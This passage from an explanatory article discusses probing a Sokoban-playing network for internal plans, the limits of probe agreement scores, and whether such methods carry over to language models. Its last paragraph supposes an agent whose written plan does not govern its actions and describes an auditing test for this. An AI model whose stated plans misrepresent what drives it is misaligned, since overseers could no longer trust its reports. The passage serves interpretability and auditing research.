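Probe errors would also reduce agreement, so a low score would not necessarily mean that the network's plans conflict. If the box probe and the player probe each read 90% of moves correctly and their errors were independent, they would both be right only 81% of the time, even if the network's own plans matched perfectly. The probes also give only the next direction for each square, so the plan of a player who has to cross the same square twice in different directions would look incomplete. A high score would not show that the player can reach the right square in time, so the route would need a separate check.

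A stronger test would combine this measure with an intervention. The researchers could change a box's planned route, then read the player's plan at each round of computation to see whether it changes to fit the new route. They could also change the player's plan and read the box's plan to see whether the player's plan influences it in turn.

### From Sokoban to language models

Researchers can look for a plan inside a Sokoban-playing network unusually easily. The network's internal grid matches the board, so they know where to look for information about each square. There are only four directions to look for, and playing the level to the end provides the labels for training a probe. When a language model is asked to compare two shops, researchers don't know in advance which part of the network, if any, represents step 3, and they have no complete list of the subtasks it might plan. The model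 may also write part of its plan as text and read it back later, in which case a probe at one moment would find only a fragment of the plan.

The results are fairly robust within Sokoban. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels in four more separately trained copies of the network. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game. But both groups warn against assuming that other networks learn the same algorithm. Some behaviour is still unexplained even in Sokoban, such as how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

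There is some evidence that language models look ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues cite studies that found models anticipating later words in poetry and later moves in simple block-stacking problems. These sequences are short and very different from a plan with several levels.

Even when a language-model agent writes its plan down, probes could show whether that plan guides its actions, which reading the plan cannot. An auditor can begin without access to the network's internals by editing one subtask in the written plan and watching what the agent does. If the agent carries on as before, the written plan is not controlling that part of its behaviour, and the auditor could then use a probe to look for what does control it.
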